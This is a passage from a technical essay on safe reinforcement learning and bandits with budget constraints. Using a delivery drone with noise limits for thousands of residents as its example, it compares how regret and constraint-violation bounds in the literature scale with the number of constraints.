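If ζ is negative, no policy meets all the limits, and the operator has to change either the limits or the drone's task. The linear program for ζ still has a solution, and −ζ is the smallest amount that, added to every limit, makes the problem feasible. For example, if sorties in the second town last 20 steps but everyone's limit is 0.15, ζ is −0.05. Raising the limits to 0.2 makes the problem feasible with zero slack, so strict learning would require raising them a little further.

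A uniform increase can raise limits that don't need to change. Suppose take-off alone causes 1.5 units of noise for the resident beside the depot, whose limit is 1, and everyone else's limit is easy to meet. Then ζ is −0.5, and a uniform increase would raise all 10,000 limits by 0.5 when only hers is too low. The operator can identify her limit as the problem because the least favourable weights fall entirely on her. The operator can then set her limit to 1.5, leave her out of the program and solve it again for the other 9,999 residents. If this second problem has positive slack, those residents can keep their original limits.

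The operator could instead minimise the total excess, which is also a linear program, with one additional unknown per resident for the amount above her limit. But the total does not depend on how the excess is shared among residents. In the second town with limits of 0.15 and one resident per zone, the limits add up to 15 units and the drone makes 20, so the total excess is at least 5. A policy that spreads the noise evenly puts each of the 100 residents 0.05 above her limit. Another policy keeps 99 of them exactly at their limits and puts the last one 5 units above hers. Both policies reach the minimum total, so minimising it cannot rule out the second, whereas maximising the smallest margin selects the first.

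## Regret and violation while the agent is still learning

An online learner has to fly before it has a good policy, and the residents hear those flights too. Müller and colleagues point out that some violations are unavoidable without prior knowledge, because the learner can't know that an action is unsafe until it has tried it. Theorists therefore bound the excess noise that adds up over K episodes. Depending on the algorithm, these bounds grow with the number of constraints m at rates from log m to m³. They also differ in what they count as excess, which matters to the residents as much as the rate.

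### Harm now, quiet later

Let π_k be the policy that the drone follows in episode k. The two standard totals for resident i are

weak violation = Σ (Cᵢ(π_k) − bᵢ)

strong violation = Σ max{0, Cᵢ(π_k) − bᵢ}

where both sums run over the K episodes.

Suppose a resident's limit is 1 unit of noise per sortie. The policy exposes her to 3 units per sortie for the first 1,000 sorties, which puts her 2,000 units over her limit, and then to 0.5 units for the next 4,000, which puts her 2,000 under. Her weak violation is zero because the two cancel, but her strong violation is 2,000 because it counts only the excess. If she moves away after the first 1,000 sorties, she has had all of the excess noise and none of the quieter sorties meant to offset it.

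The weak bounds of Efroni and colleagues partly protect against this because they hold throughout learning, not just at the end. After 1,000 sorties the resident's weak violation is 2,000, so any bound below 2,000 at that point rules out the example. But no such bound rules out rapid alternation. If the noise alternates between 2 units and none each sortie, the weak violation never exceeds 1, while the strong violation grows by 1 every two sorties. Primal-dual methods can oscillate like this, as in the earlier example with three regions.

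Regret has the same two versions. Weak regret lets the extra reward from breaking the constraints offset episodes with too little reward, while strong regret counts only the shortfalls. A learner that alternates between policies that break the constraints and overly cautious ones that earn too little reward can therefore have zero weak regret and zero weak violation without ever using a good policy.

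Like the limits themselves, both kinds of violation concern expected noise. Capping the noise of a single flight requires budgets on realised totals.

### The worst-affected resident and the whole town

With many residents, one also has to decide how to combine their totals. Efroni and colleagues add up each resident's excess over time and report the largest total, which doesn't show how many residents were affected. If the largest total is 100 units, one resident may have suffered 100 units and everyone else nothing, or all 10,000 may have suffered 100 units each, which makes a million. A bound on the sum over residents doesn't show how the excess was distributed. If the sum is 10,000 units, each resident may have borne one unit, or one resident may have borne them all.

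Multiplying the largest violation by m bounds the sum of the violations, but often loosely. In a town of 10,000 residents, with 100 per zone and at most four neighbouring zones, one step of flight causes at most 220 units of noise across all residents, so a sortie causes at most 4,400. Multiplying the maximum of 20 units per resident by 10,000 gives a bound of 200,000.

The worst-affected resident's total violation can also be low even when the drone often breaks someone's limit. If each of 10,000 sorties puts a different resident one unit above her limit, no resident's strong violation exceeds 1, even though every sortie breaks someone's limit.

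Müller and colleagues note that if strong violation grows more slowly than the number of episodes K, the share of episodes in which any constraint fails by at least ε shrinks to zero. If each resident's strong violation is at most V, her constraint can fail by that much in at most V/ε episodes. These episodes may differ between residents, so the town could have up to m·V/ε of them. Müller and colleagues avoid the factor m by bounding the largest excess in each episode before summing over episodes.

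### Optimistic linear programming

The method that depends least on m also extends the known-model case most directly. Before each episode, the learner of Efroni and colleagues solves an extended linear program like that of HasanzadeZonuzy and colleagues. The reward and costs are also unknown, so the learner builds confidence intervals for them too and uses the lowest plausible cost for each resident.

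As before, the chosen policy can exceed a limit only by as much as this optimistic model understates the noise. This error shrinks as data accumulate, and the proof adds up the errors without using quiet episodes to cancel noisy ones. Strong regret and strong violation are therefore both at most about

√(S³AH⁴K)

ignoring constants, logarithms and terms that don't grow with K. For the drone, this is 1.3 million times √K. Since no sortie can cause more than 20 units of excess, the bound is informative only after 4 billion sorties. It guarantees an average excess below 0.09 units after about 200 trillion.

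The number of residents affects only the logarithm in the cost intervals. After n visits to a state-action pair at a given step, the margin for each cost is

√(2 · ln(6SAH(m+1)K/δ) / n)

With K = 10 billion and δ = 0.05, this margin is 11% wider for 10,000 residents than for one. The intervals for the transitions don't depend on m. But the result requires the learner to observe every resident's cost at every step.

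The method doesn't need Slater slack either. It assumes only that some policy satisfies all the constraints, so it still works if adding the last constraint reduces the slack to zero.

Optimism affects who bears the harm. The learner subtracts its margin of error from the estimated noise, so it treats a manoeuvre it has rarely tried as quiet for everyone nearby. People in seldom-visited zones may therefore hear too much noise until the learner has enough data to correct the estimate.

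### The price of additive multiplier updates

Solving a large linear program before every episode is slow, so Efroni and colleagues also analyse two methods based on Lagrange multipliers. Their dual method computes the best policy for the current multipliers in an optimistic model. Their primal-dual method needs less computation because it only adjusts the previous policy. Both then change each multiplier in proportion to the estimated violation of its constraint.

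They could prove only weak bounds for these methods. The dual method's weak violation is at most about √(m·S³AH⁴K), which is √m times the linear program's bound. With 10,000 residents, this factor is 100, so guaranteeing the same average violation takes 10,000 times as many sorties. The primal-dual method adds mH²√K to the violation bound and mρH²√K to the regret bound. Here ρ is the reward lost by some strictly feasible policy, divided by its smallest margin. For a safest policy, ρ is at most H/ζ. At a slack of 0.25, ρ can be 80, and the added regret term for 10,000 residents is then about 250 times the linear program's bound.

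One source of these factors is the way the methods update the multipliers. Let g_k be the list of all m excesses in episode k. An additive update moves the multipliers in the direction of g_k by a step of size η. The standard analysis of such steps compares the multipliers used over time with any fixed list λ, and bounds the difference in total penalties by

‖λ‖²/(2η) + (η/2) · Σ ‖g_k‖²

where ‖·‖ is Euclidean length. The first term is the cost of travelling from zero to λ in small steps, and the second is the cost of overshooting with large ones. If each excess lies between −H and H, ‖g_k‖² can be as large as mH². With the best step size and a total multiplier of at most Λ, the bound becomes

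ΛH · √(mK)

Residents who are below their limits contribute to this length too. If all 10,000 are exactly one unit below, g_k has length 100.

A multiplicative update instead multiplies each λᵢ by exp(η · excess) and rescales the list if its sum exceeds Λ. Its standard bound depends on the largest entry of g_k instead of the length:

ΛH · √(2K · ln(m+1))

For 10,000 residents, the factor √m is 100, while √(2 ln(m+1)) is 4.3.

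The primal-dual method of Efroni and colleagues updates the policy multiplicatively, scaling each action's probability by an exponential of its estimated value, so the number of actions A enters that part of the bound only through log A. But it updates the Lagrange multipliers additively, as do the later methods of Müller and colleagues and of Zuo, Wang and He (2026) in *Near-Constant Strong Violation and Last-Iterate Convergence for Online CMDPs*. Miryoosefi and Jin's reward-free method also uses additive updates.

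Changing the update alone would not lower the drone's bound to that of the linear program. Since the correct multipliers sum to at most H/ζ, suppose the operator caps their sum at Λ = 2H/ζ. By the standard argument, additive updates then contribute at most 2H√(mK) to a resident's weak violation, and multiplicative updates contribute at most 2H√(2K ln(m+1)). For the drone, these are 4,000√K and about 170√K, both small next to the 1.3 million √K from estimating the environment.

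The larger penalty arises because √m also multiplies the estimation error in the bound of Efroni and colleagues. If the learner misjudges every resident's noise by e, the list of errors has Euclidean length e√m. But if the multipliers sum to at most Λ, the errors change the total penalty by at most Λe, however many residents there are. A method that controls the sum of the multipliers and updates them multiplicatively should therefore achieve a bound on weak violation close to the linear program's bound on strong violation, with m appearing only in logarithms, though it could still oscillate.

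### Starting from a policy known to be safe

The learner can avoid violations altogether if it starts with a policy whose cost is strictly below the limit. *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) combines optimism about reward with pessimism about cost. Its first algorithm repeats the safe policy until a cautious estimate of that policy's cost is no higher than the midpoint between its true cost and the limit. From then on, it uses a linear program to choose the policy with the highest optimistic reward among those whose cautious cost estimate is within the limit.

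The learner learns nothing about flying from a safe policy that keeps the drone on the ground. But once its estimate for the grounded drone is good enough, it can mix in an untried manoeuvre with a small probability, learn from the occasional attempt, and raise the probability as the estimate improves.

The algorithm's margins make this very slow. If there is one resident with a limit of 1, and K = 1 trillion and δ = 0.05, the drone would have to stay grounded for about 300 billion sorties before the cautious estimate of its noise fell to 0.5, even though it makes no noise while grounded. It could then try a new manoeuvre in about one sortie in 28,000. An operator who already knows that a grounded drone is silent could skip this grounded phase.

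With probability at least 1 − δ, no policy the algorithm uses exceeds the limit, and regret is at most about

(H³/ζ) · √(S³AK)

where ζ is the margin of the known policy. This is H/ζ times the regret bound for the optimistic linear program. There is no difference between weak and strong regret here, because a policy that keeps the limit can't earn more than the best such policy.

The theorem covers one constraint. With m constraints, the linear program would need m cautious inequalities, and the starting policy would have to be strictly safe for every resident. The argument appears to extend with an extra log m in the margins, so m would matter mainly through ζ. In the town where m people share the drone's service, ζ is H/(2m), so the factor H/ζ is 2m, or 20,000 for 10,000 people.

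The second algorithm of Liu, Zhou and colleagues requires the amount of slack as an input, but not a policy that provides it. It uses a Lagrange multiplier and tightens the limit by an amount that shrinks roughly as 1/√k. The later margins together cancel the earlier excess, as for the resident who hears too much noise at first and gets extra quiet later, so the weak violation stays below a constant however long the drone flies. For a limit of 1 and a slack of 1, that constant is about 30 trillion units even without its logarithmic factors.

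### Damping the oscillation

Efroni and colleagues left open whether a Lagrangian method could have strong guarantees. Müller, Ramponi and colleagues (2023) proved strong bounds that grow as √K for one such method in *Cancellation-Free Regret Bounds for Lagrangian Approaches in Constrained Markov Decision Processes*. In a follow-up, Müller and colleagues note that this method is computationally inefficient and introduce the first primal-dual algorithm with strong bounds that grow more slowly than K.

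Their method adds two terms to the Lagrangian:

L(π, λ) + τ · (entropy of π + ½‖λ‖²)

The policy player maximises this expression and the multiplier player minimises it. Entropy measures how random the policy's choices are, so the first term favours more random policies. The second term penalises large multipliers, so each update shrinks every multiplier by a fraction ητ before adding the usual correction. Together, the two terms give the game a unique solution and move both players towards it.

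The three-region example shows why entropy helps. Policies tie at the correct multipliers, and entropy breaks the tie in favour of the most random one, which is the correct policy in this example.

Müller and colleagues proved that strong regret and strong violation grow at most as K^(13/14) over K episodes. The bound on the average per episode therefore shrinks only as K^(−1/14), so halving it takes 2¹⁴ = 16,384 times as many episodes.

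The bound also contains a term proportional to m^(3/2)/ζ². The step size is proportional to ζ/m, so convergence takes longer as m grows, which accounts for one factor of m. The remaining √m comes from the initial distance between the multipliers and their targets. All m multipliers start at zero, and the proof allows each target to be as high as the maximum λ_max, so this distance can be as large as √m·λ_max. For 10,000 residents, m^(3/2) is one million, and offsetting that factor would take 10⁸⁴ times as many episodes.

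At least part of this dependence on m is avoidable. The argument that bounds the sum of ordinary multipliers also works with the two added terms, and shows that the sum is at most H(1 + τ log A)/ζ. The starting distance then no longer needs to grow with √m, which should reduce m^(3/2) to m.

In simulations, the damping worked far better than the theorem suggests. The environment had five states, five actions, five steps and one constraint that conflicted with the reward. The standard primal-dual method kept violating the constraint, and changing its step size altered the frequency of the oscillations but not their size. The new method's oscillations died down. Müller and colleagues tuned its parameters by experiment because the theoretical values would have needed many more episodes to show a benefit.

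Faster rates are possible. According to Zuo and colleagues, *Optimal Strong Regret and Violation in Constrained MDPs via Policy Optimization* (Stradi, Castiglioni and colleagues, 2024) achieves √K for both strong regret and strong violation without a known safe policy. However, convergence holds only for the average of the policies, so the last policy may still be poor. The same group's *Learning Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints* (2024) lets an adversary choose the losses and achieves nearly constant strong violation with weak regret of √K.

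### A margin that covers every episode

The shrinking margin of Liu, Zhou and colleagues offsets earlier excess only in the total across episodes. Zuo and colleagues make the margin large enough to cover the error in each later episode separately. Their FlexDOME algorithm combines the damping terms with a margin that shrinks roughly as k^(−1/6). The learning errors shrink at least as fast, so after some number of episodes the policy no longer exceeds any limit. The strong violation then stops growing, apart from logarithmic factors in the bound. However, the margin keeps reducing reward, which leads to strong regret of up to K^(5/6).

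"Near-constant" in the paper's title refers to growth with the number of episodes. The constant itself depends heavily on m. Until the margin has fallen to half the slack, the tightened problem may have no solution, and the proof simply allows the maximum excess of H in every episode. This phase lasts for about

(H³ · C_B)³

episodes, where C_B is roughly proportional to m/ζ, and the expression leaves out logarithms and further factors of 1/ζ. For the drone with one resident and a slack of 0.25, it is about 7 × 10³⁷ sorties. With 10,000 residents it is a trillion times longer, because it grows as m³.

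Even m³ may underestimate how the constant grows with m. The convergence proof contains a factor of about exp(ηH(1 + 4mH/ζ)), which is negligible only when the step size η is small compared with ζ/(mH²). Müller and colleagues divide their step size by m to keep a similar factor small. The step size of Zuo and colleagues starts at 1 and falls as k^(−5/6) regardless of m, so the early episodes may add much more to the constant.

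Zuo and colleagues' experiments used 20 states, five actions, five steps and a single constraint, so they don't test how the results depend on the number of constraints, m. Over five runs, FlexDOME had almost no violation, while the two comparison methods oscillated. Zuo and colleagues had multiplied the theoretical margin by 0.00001 because it was too conservative.

The table leaves out constants, logarithms, lower-order terms and, for the dual and primal-dual methods, a factor of 1 + 1/ρ in the violation.

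| Method | Regret | Violation | Role of m | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efroni and colleagues, linear program | strong, √(S³AH⁴K) | strong, √(S³AH⁴K) | log m | a feasible policy exists |
| Efroni and colleagues, dual | weak, √(S³AH⁴K) + ρ√(mH²K) | weak, √(mS³AH⁴K) | √m | positive slack |
| Efroni and colleagues, primal-dual | weak, √(S³AH⁴K) + mρH²√K | weak, √(mS³AH⁴K) + mH²√K | √m to m | positive slack |
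| Liu, Zhou and colleagues, linear program | strong, (H³/ζ)√(S³AK) | zero | proved for m = 1 | known safe policy |
| Liu, Zhou and colleagues, primal-dual | weak, (H³/ζ)√(S³AK) | weak, constant in K | proved for m = 1 | known slack |
| Müller and colleagues | strong, K^(13/14) | strong, K^(13/14) | m^(3/2)/ζ² | positive slack |
| Zuo and colleagues | strong, K^(5/6) | strong, nearly constant in K | at least m³ in the constant | positive slack |

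### Which factors of m are necessary?

The linear program achieves strong guarantees for the same kind of CMDP with a factor of only log m, provided that the learner sees every cost. The larger factors of √m, m and m^(3/2) are therefore not inherent to the problem, and result from using algorithms that need less computation or from looser proofs.

The m³ in FlexDOME's constant is harder to judge because FlexDOME guarantees nearly constant strong violation, which the optimistic linear program doesn't. But Zuo and colleagues don't prove that this guarantee requires m³, and the cautious linear program of Liu, Zhou and colleagues suggests that a learner with a known safe policy needs far less.

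Lower bounds do little to show that the large factors are necessary. Müller and colleagues cite a √K lower bound on weak regret that holds even without constraints. The √min{m,S} bound of Wu and colleagues doesn't directly apply to a fixed CMDP. In that setting, the earlier example of one exceptional resident supports only a logarithmic factor under full feedback.

The conclusion changes if the operator can phone only one resident after each sortie. Each resident then provides 1/m of the reports, so the error in her estimated noise is about √m times as large. The linear program's violation bound would gain a similar factor in its cost-estimation term. Better algorithms are unlikely to remove this factor in general, because the number of reports needed grows in proportion to m when the residents' noise levels are unrelated.

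### Protecting some residents at the expense of others

All these bounds give every resident the same protection, but an operator may want stricter protection for some, such as hospital patients. Singh, Gupta and Shroff (2020), in *Learning in Markov Decision Processes under Constraints*, define a separate regret for the reward and for each of the m costs. In a system that runs continuously for T steps, each regret grows at most as about T^(2/3). They also show how to reduce the regret for chosen costs by accepting more regret for the reward and the remaining costs.

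FlexDOME could allow a similar choice because it has a separate margin for each constraint, although Zuo and colleagues set all the margins equal. A larger margin for one resident protects her from the learner's errors but may shift the noise elsewhere.

In the town where the drone must hover for 20 steps over 100 occupied zones, each resident has a noise limit of 0.25 units. If the operator gives residents of 50 zones an extra margin of 0.1, they hear at most 0.15 units each. The other 50 zones must then receive at least 12.5 units, an average of 0.25 each, which is exactly the limit. If the operator extends the margin to 60 zones, the remaining 40 must receive at least 11 units, an average of 0.275 each. Even if the drone spreads this noise evenly, every resident of those 40 zones accumulates 25 units of strong violation per 1,000 sorties, and more data will not reduce it.

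## Harm budgets that must not be overdrawn

The limits so far cap expected noise, so a resident can hear more than her limit through bad luck alone. A harm budget instead caps the noise she actually hears over the whole run. Suppose that under some policy, each sortie has an independent 50% chance of making one unit of noise at her home. Over 10,000 sorties her expected total is 5,000 units, which meets a limit of 0.51 per sortie. But the policy has about a 2% chance of overdrawing a fixed budget of 5,100 units. Among 10,000 such residents, it would overdraw more than 200 budgets on average.

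### The unluckiest resident

Hoeffding's inequality and a union bound show that, with 95% probability, none of the m residents' totals exceeds its mean by more than √(K · ln(m/0.05)/2). For K = 10,000 sorties, this is 122 units for one resident, 247 for 10,000 and 290 for a million. The worst total among m people can therefore exceed its mean by order √(K log m). *Adversarial Bandits with Knapsacks* (Immorlica, Sankararaman and colleagues, 2018) uses a version of this bound that also holds when the learner changes its behaviour in response to what it observes.

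The bound holds whether or not the residents' noise is independent, but the worst total's growth with m depends on that independence. If everyone heard the same flights, the worst total would be the same as any one resident's. The excess shrinks relative to the mean as the run gets longer. For 10,000 residents, it falls from 5% of the mean after 10,000 sorties to 0.5% after a million.

An operator who keeps a running total for every home can avoid some of this bad luck. In the town where the drone must hover over 100 occupied zones for 20 steps per sortie, the mean total after 10,000 sorties is 2,000 units per zone. If the drone picks a zone at random for each step, the unluckiest zone gets about 110 units more than that. If it visits the zones in turn, each gets exactly 2,000.

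### Stopping when the first budget runs out

*Bandits with Knapsacks* (Badanidiyuru, Kleinberg and Slivkins, 2013) adds budgets to the bandit problem. The learner has A arms and m budgets. In each of up to T rounds, it picks an arm, then sees a reward and the amount used from each budget, all between 0 and 1. Play stops as soon as the learner exceeds any budget. For the drone, the arms might be ten standard routes, and exceeding one resident's budget would ground it for the rest of the year.

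This rule lets the last round overdraw a budget by up to one unit. Badanidiyuru and colleagues note that the learner could instead avoid any arm that might break a budget in the current round. This has the same effect as changing each budget by at most one unit, which does not significantly change their regret bounds.

Budgets make it important to mix arms. Suppose a drone can fly m routes, each of which earns 1 per flight and does one unit of harm to a different resident. If every resident's harm budget is B, a drone that always flies the same route earns B before it has to stop, while one that rotates through the routes earns mB. The best policy may also react to the remaining budgets, and Badanidiyuru and colleagues doubt that an efficient algorithm can compute it. They therefore compare their learner with a linear program whose value is at least as high as that policy's reward.

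Their primal-dual algorithm puts a price on each budget and multiplies the price by a factor that depends on the estimated cost each time the learner acts. It then picks the arm with the highest ratio of reward to priced cost, using optimistic estimates of both. Its regret is at most about

√log(mT) · (√(A · OPT) + OPT · √(A/B))

plus a smaller term that also contains m only in a logarithm. OPT is the best expected total reward and B is the smallest budget. Over 100,000 sorties, going from one resident to 10,000 raises the first factor by 34%. With ten routes, budgets of 10,000 and an OPT of 50,000, the expression in brackets is about 2,300, or 4.6% of OPT.

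Adding residents can also increase regret by lowering the smallest budget. If one resident has a budget of 100 instead of 10,000, √(A/B) rises from 0.03 to 0.32. Badanidiyuru and colleagues proved that, in the worst case, regret must depend on the smallest budget in this way. Their lower bound uses only one budget that can run out, so it doesn't show that the logarithm of m is necessary.

The multiplicative price update matters here, as it did for Lagrange multipliers. The same paper's other algorithm, which has no prices and explores the arms as evenly as possible, has an extra factor of √m in its bound, or 100 for 10,000 residents.

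An algorithm can also keep the logarithmic dependence on the number of constraints without using dual variables. In *Bandits with concave rewards and convex knapsacks*, Agrawal and Devanur (2014) solve a linear program before every round, using optimistic estimates of rewards and costs. As with strict feasibility, they plan with tighter limits than the real ones, and shrinking every budget by a fraction ε reduces the reward by at most a fraction ε. Their regret matches that of the primal-dual algorithm, up to logarithmic factors.

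Agrawal and Devanur also bound how far the average costs can end up from a permitted region. Their bound depends on the choice of norm, as it does for Miryoosefi and Jin's method. Measuring Euclidean distance instead of the worst-affected resident's excess adds a factor of √m.

Some bounds with a better dependence on T become useless when the number of budgets, m, is large. *Logarithmic regret bounds for Bandits with Knapsacks* (2015) gives bounds for specific reward and cost distributions that are polynomials of degree m in the number of arms, A. With ten arms, A^m is 1,000 for three budgets and 10^10000 for 10,000 budgets.

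### How large a budget has to be

In the bandit problem, the learner has to discover how much of each budget an arm uses. In online packing, it sees a request's reward and how much of each budget the request would use before deciding whether to accept it, but it doesn't know which requests will come later. For example, the operator might receive a year's delivery orders one at a time, learning as each arrives exactly how much noise it would make at every home. The operator can't go back to an order it has refused or undo noise it has already made.

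Agrawal, Wang and Ye (2009), in *A Dynamic Near-Optimal Algorithm for Online Linear Programming*, proved that m matters even here. They assume that the requests arrive in random order and measure budgets in units of the most that one request can cost one person. To lose no more than a fraction ε of the best achievable value, any algorithm needs budgets of at least about

log(m)/ε²

in the worst case. With a single budget, the requirement is about 1/ε².

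The proof gives each of m = 2^z residents a different label of z binary digits. For each digit, there are two kinds of order: one disturbs every resident whose digit is 1, and the other disturbs the rest. With eight residents, there are three such pairs. Any three kinds chosen one from each pair will always have a resident they all disturb, so orders from different pairs draw on the same budgets.

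The orders of the first kind are all worth 4. Those of the second kind are worth 1, 2 or 3, and a near-optimal plan accepts about B/z of them from each pair. The operator should accept an order worth 2 only if too few orders worth 3 will arrive, but the number that will arrive is random. The operator therefore loses about √(B/z) per pair to wrong decisions, and about √(zB) over all z pairs. Since the best total value is at most 7B, the fraction lost is of order √(z/B). The logarithm appears because 2^z residents allow only z such pairs.

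Agrawal and colleagues' own algorithm needs much larger budgets, of order m · log(n/ε)/ε² for n requests. It learns a multiplier for each budget from the early requests, and the proof must cover up to nᵐ sets of decisions that these multipliers could produce. This introduces a factor of m, as with the grid of multipliers.

*Primal Beats Dual on Online Packing LPs in the Random-Order Model* (Kesselheim, Radke and colleagues, 2013) removed this factor by not using prices. As each request arrives, the algorithm solves the linear program for the requests so far, with each budget scaled to the fraction of requests that have arrived. After a quarter of the requests, for example, it uses a quarter of each budget. It accepts the latest request with the probability given by the solution, unless doing so would overdraw a budget.

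It needs budgets of only about log(d)/ε², where d is the largest number of people that one order affects. An order can fail only if one of the people it affects has too little budget left, so the union bound covers d people instead of m. The table applies the three formulas with ε = 0.1, natural logarithms, a million orders and d = 500. The formulas omit constants, so the growth down each column is more informative than the individual values.

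| m | Lower bound, ln(m)/ε² | Kesselheim and colleagues, ln(d)/ε² | Agrawal and colleagues' algorithm, m · ln(n/ε)/ε² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 461 | 461 | 161,000 |
| 10,000 | 921 | 621 | 16 million |
| 1,000,000 | 1,382 | 621 | 1.6 billion |

The second column can fall below the first because each order in the lower-bound example disturbs half the residents. If each order disturbs only 500 people, the required budgets don't increase as the town grows. The last column isn't useful for 10,000 residents, because a million orders can't make 16 million units of noise at one home.

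Harms that people can tolerate only a few times are harder to handle. If each resident accepts at most five awakenings a year, B is 5, far below any of these figures. Kesselheim and colleagues proved that an algorithm that knows B and d can still obtain a fraction of order d^(−1/(B−1)) of the best value. For d = 500, this expression is 0.21 with a budget of five awakenings and 0.002 with a budget of two.

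### When the past does not predict the future

When requests arrive in random order, the learner can treat early requests as a sample of later ones. Immorlica and colleagues instead let an adversary choose the rewards and costs for every round of the bandit problem. They compare the learner with the best fixed mixture of arms in hindsight.

A small example shows why the learner can no longer come close to this benchmark. A resident has a budget of 500 units, and each day's delivery uses one. For the first 500 days, each delivery earns 0.5. For the next 500 days, each earns either 1 or nothing, and the operator can't tell which in advance. The best fixed mixture earns 250 if the later deliveries are worthless and 375 if they are valuable. An operator who uses 400 units in the first half earns 200 or 300, which is 80% of the benchmark in both cases. Using more or less in the first half lowers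 the percentage in one of the two cases.

Immorlica and colleagues extended this idea to prove that, even with only one budget, the benchmark's reward can exceed any learner's by a factor of order log T. However, their algorithm guarantees only about a fraction 2/((m+1) · ln T) of the benchmark's reward, which is about 1/69,000 for m = 10,000 residents and T = 1,000,000 rounds. They attribute the factor of m to a pessimistic step in the proof of this guarantee, which replaces the harm to one resident in each round with the total harm to all residents.

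Kesselheim and Singla (2020), in *Online Learning with Vector Costs and Bandits with Knapsacks*, reduced the ratio to order log m · log T. Their algorithm combines the residents' running totals Λᵢ into a single number,

(1/η) · ln Σ exp(η · Λᵢ)

which is at least the largest total and exceeds it by at most ln(m)/η. The algorithm penalises each arm by roughly how much it would raise this number. The simpler rule of keeping the largest total as low as possible can go badly wrong. Offered a choice between 0.99 units of noise for all 10,000 residents and one unit for a single resident picked at random, it would disturb everyone.

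If the learner knows the benchmark's reward in advance, the log T factor disappears, and the main term in the guarantee is 1/(20 · ln m) of the benchmark. This is about 1/92 for m = 100 residents, 1/184 for 10,000 and 1/276 for a million.

Kesselheim and Singla also proved that a factor of order log m is unavoidable, even for a learner with this knowledge. Suppose there are 8,192 residents and 13 phases of equal length, and every flight earns 1. In the first phase, each flight disturbs either one half of the residents or the other. A coin toss then decides which half the drone will never disturb again, and the next phase splits the other half in the same way.

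The best arm in hindsight always disturbs the half that is about to drop out, so nobody hears noise in more than one phase. The learner can't predict the tosses, so it does best by dividing its flights equally between the two halves. The resident who remains until the end hears about half of all flights. If each resident's budget covers one phase of constant noise, the learner uses up this last resident's budget after about two phases, while the benchmark can keep flying for all 13. Each doubling of the number of residents adds one phase to the benchmark.

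In this example, budgets also become scarcer as m grows, because each one covers only 1/log₂ m of the rounds. *Best of Many Worlds Guarantees for Online Learning with Knapsacks* (2022) describes earlier results for online allocation in which the ratio under adversarial inputs is a constant set by the problem's parameters. Whether thousands of budgets make the guarantee worse may therefore depend on how much each budget allows per round.

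### Budgets across many sorties

Full CMDPs add states and transitions to these problems. Brantley and colleagues, whose sample bound grows with m², also analysed hard budgets in episodic reinforcement learning. The method of Chen, Hu and colleagues covers only budgets within a single episode.

For budgets that cover K sorties, the operator can combine several earlier results by dividing each budget by K, subtracting a reserve, and using the remainder as a limit on expected noise per sortie. The reserve must cover both bad luck and the learner's errors. A bound on weak violation is enough for the errors, because a budget for the whole run lets quiet sorties offset noisy ones.

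Suppose each resident's harm budget averages one unit per sortie and the operator reserves 10% of it. With 10,000 residents and up to 20 units of noise per sortie, Hoeffding's inequality shows that the reserve covers bad luck for all of them, with 95% probability, after about 240,000 sorties. Under the bound for the optimistic linear program of Efroni and colleagues, covering learning errors as well takes about 160 trillion sorties, even ignoring constants and logarithms. At least according to the proven bounds, learning the environment is therefore a much larger obstacle than bad luck across all 10,000 residents.

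The operator can protect the residents before then. If it grounds the drone as soon as any resident has less than 20 units left, no sortie can overdraw a budget, however poor the learner's estimates are. Under this rule, a reserve that is too small reduces deliveries instead of causing excess noise.

This rule works only if the drone has a harmless action available and every home has a meter. A drone that must always hover over someone has no harmless action. Without the meters, an operator who can phone only one resident after each flight can't tell when a budget is about to run out.

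## Computing a policy under thousands of constraints

An operator who knows exactly how the drone moves and what every resident hears still has to compute a policy by solving the linear program in the occupancy measure. For the drone, this program has 20,000 unknowns, 2,000 flow equations and one constraint for each resident.

### The size of the linear program

Each noise limit is a row of up to 20,000 coefficients, so the limits for 10,000 residents can require 200 million numbers, or 1.6 gigabytes of memory. If each resident hears the drone only when it is over their own zone or four neighbouring ones, 95% of these coefficients are zero, and the rest fit into about 80 megabytes.

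Interior-point methods, a standard way to solve large linear programs, repeatedly solve a system of linear equations and usually finish within a hundred rounds. Solving a system with 2,001 rows takes about 2.7 billion arithmetic operations. With 10,000 residents, the system has 12,000 rows and takes about 580 billion operations, or several seconds on an ordinary computer. The work grows with the cube of the number of rows until there are more limits than unknowns. The solver can then rearrange the equations into a system whose size depends on the number of unknowns, so each further resident adds only to the time needed to set up the system.

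These are estimates for typical programs, but there are also worst-case guarantees. Since Khachiyan's work on the ellipsoid method, researchers have known how to solve any linear program in time polynomial in its size and in the number of digits in its coefficients (Huiberts, *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*). In November 2026, OpenAI found a strongly polynomial algorithm, for which the number of arithmetic operations doesn't depend on the number of digits. Kalai (2026), in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News on Linear Programming*, reports this result and a negative one about the simplex method, which moves from corner to corner along the edges of the feasible region. OpenAI proved that the shortest such path can be longer than any polynomial in the size of the program. Huiberts expects little practical effect, because the counterexamples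 are extremely large and real implementations don't follow the edges exactly.

Computing a policy is harder when the learner doesn't know the transitions, but mostly for reasons unrelated to m. The extended linear program has 4 million inequalities for the margins of error, and the limits of 10,000 residents add only 0.25% to that number.

### How many limits can matter

The linear program has an optimal solution with no more positive entries than constraints, a fact also used in the analysis of offline learning. The constraints that count here are the flow equations and the binding limits, which are the limits that the policy meets exactly. The flow equations account for the one positive entry that the policy needs for each zone and step it reaches. Each further entry gives the drone another manoeuvre to choose from at random and requires a binding limit.

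Feinberg and Shwartz proved a more general version in *Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming*. With m constraints, some optimal policy uses at most m more actions than a deterministic one, so it randomises in at most m states. For the drone, a state is a zone at a particular step. With one resident, the drone needs to randomise in at most one zone at one step, between two manoeuvres. With 10,000 residents, the bound allows randomisation in every state, because there are only 2,000 combinations of zone and step.

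However large m is, some set of at most 18,000 noise limits gives the same best reward as the full list. This is because the flow equations leave 20,000 − 2,000 = 18,000 unknowns free, and 18,000 binding inequalities are enough to fix them. In a town of a million people, at least 982,000 residents can therefore have a multiplier of zero.

The upper bound on the number of positive multipliers is much lower if noise depends only on the drone's zone. A policy then affects residents only through the expected time the drone spends over each of the 100 zones, so at most 100 residents need a positive multiplier. Keeping only those residents' limits gives the same optimal reward as keeping all of them, but if several policies achieve that reward, some may break the limits the operator left out.

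The operator doesn't know in advance which constraints will affect the optimal policy. One way to find them is to solve the problem with a few constraints, add those that the solution violates, and repeat. This also works for some infinite families of constraints. Another way is to use Lagrange multipliers to identify the relevant constraints.

### A learner and a regulator

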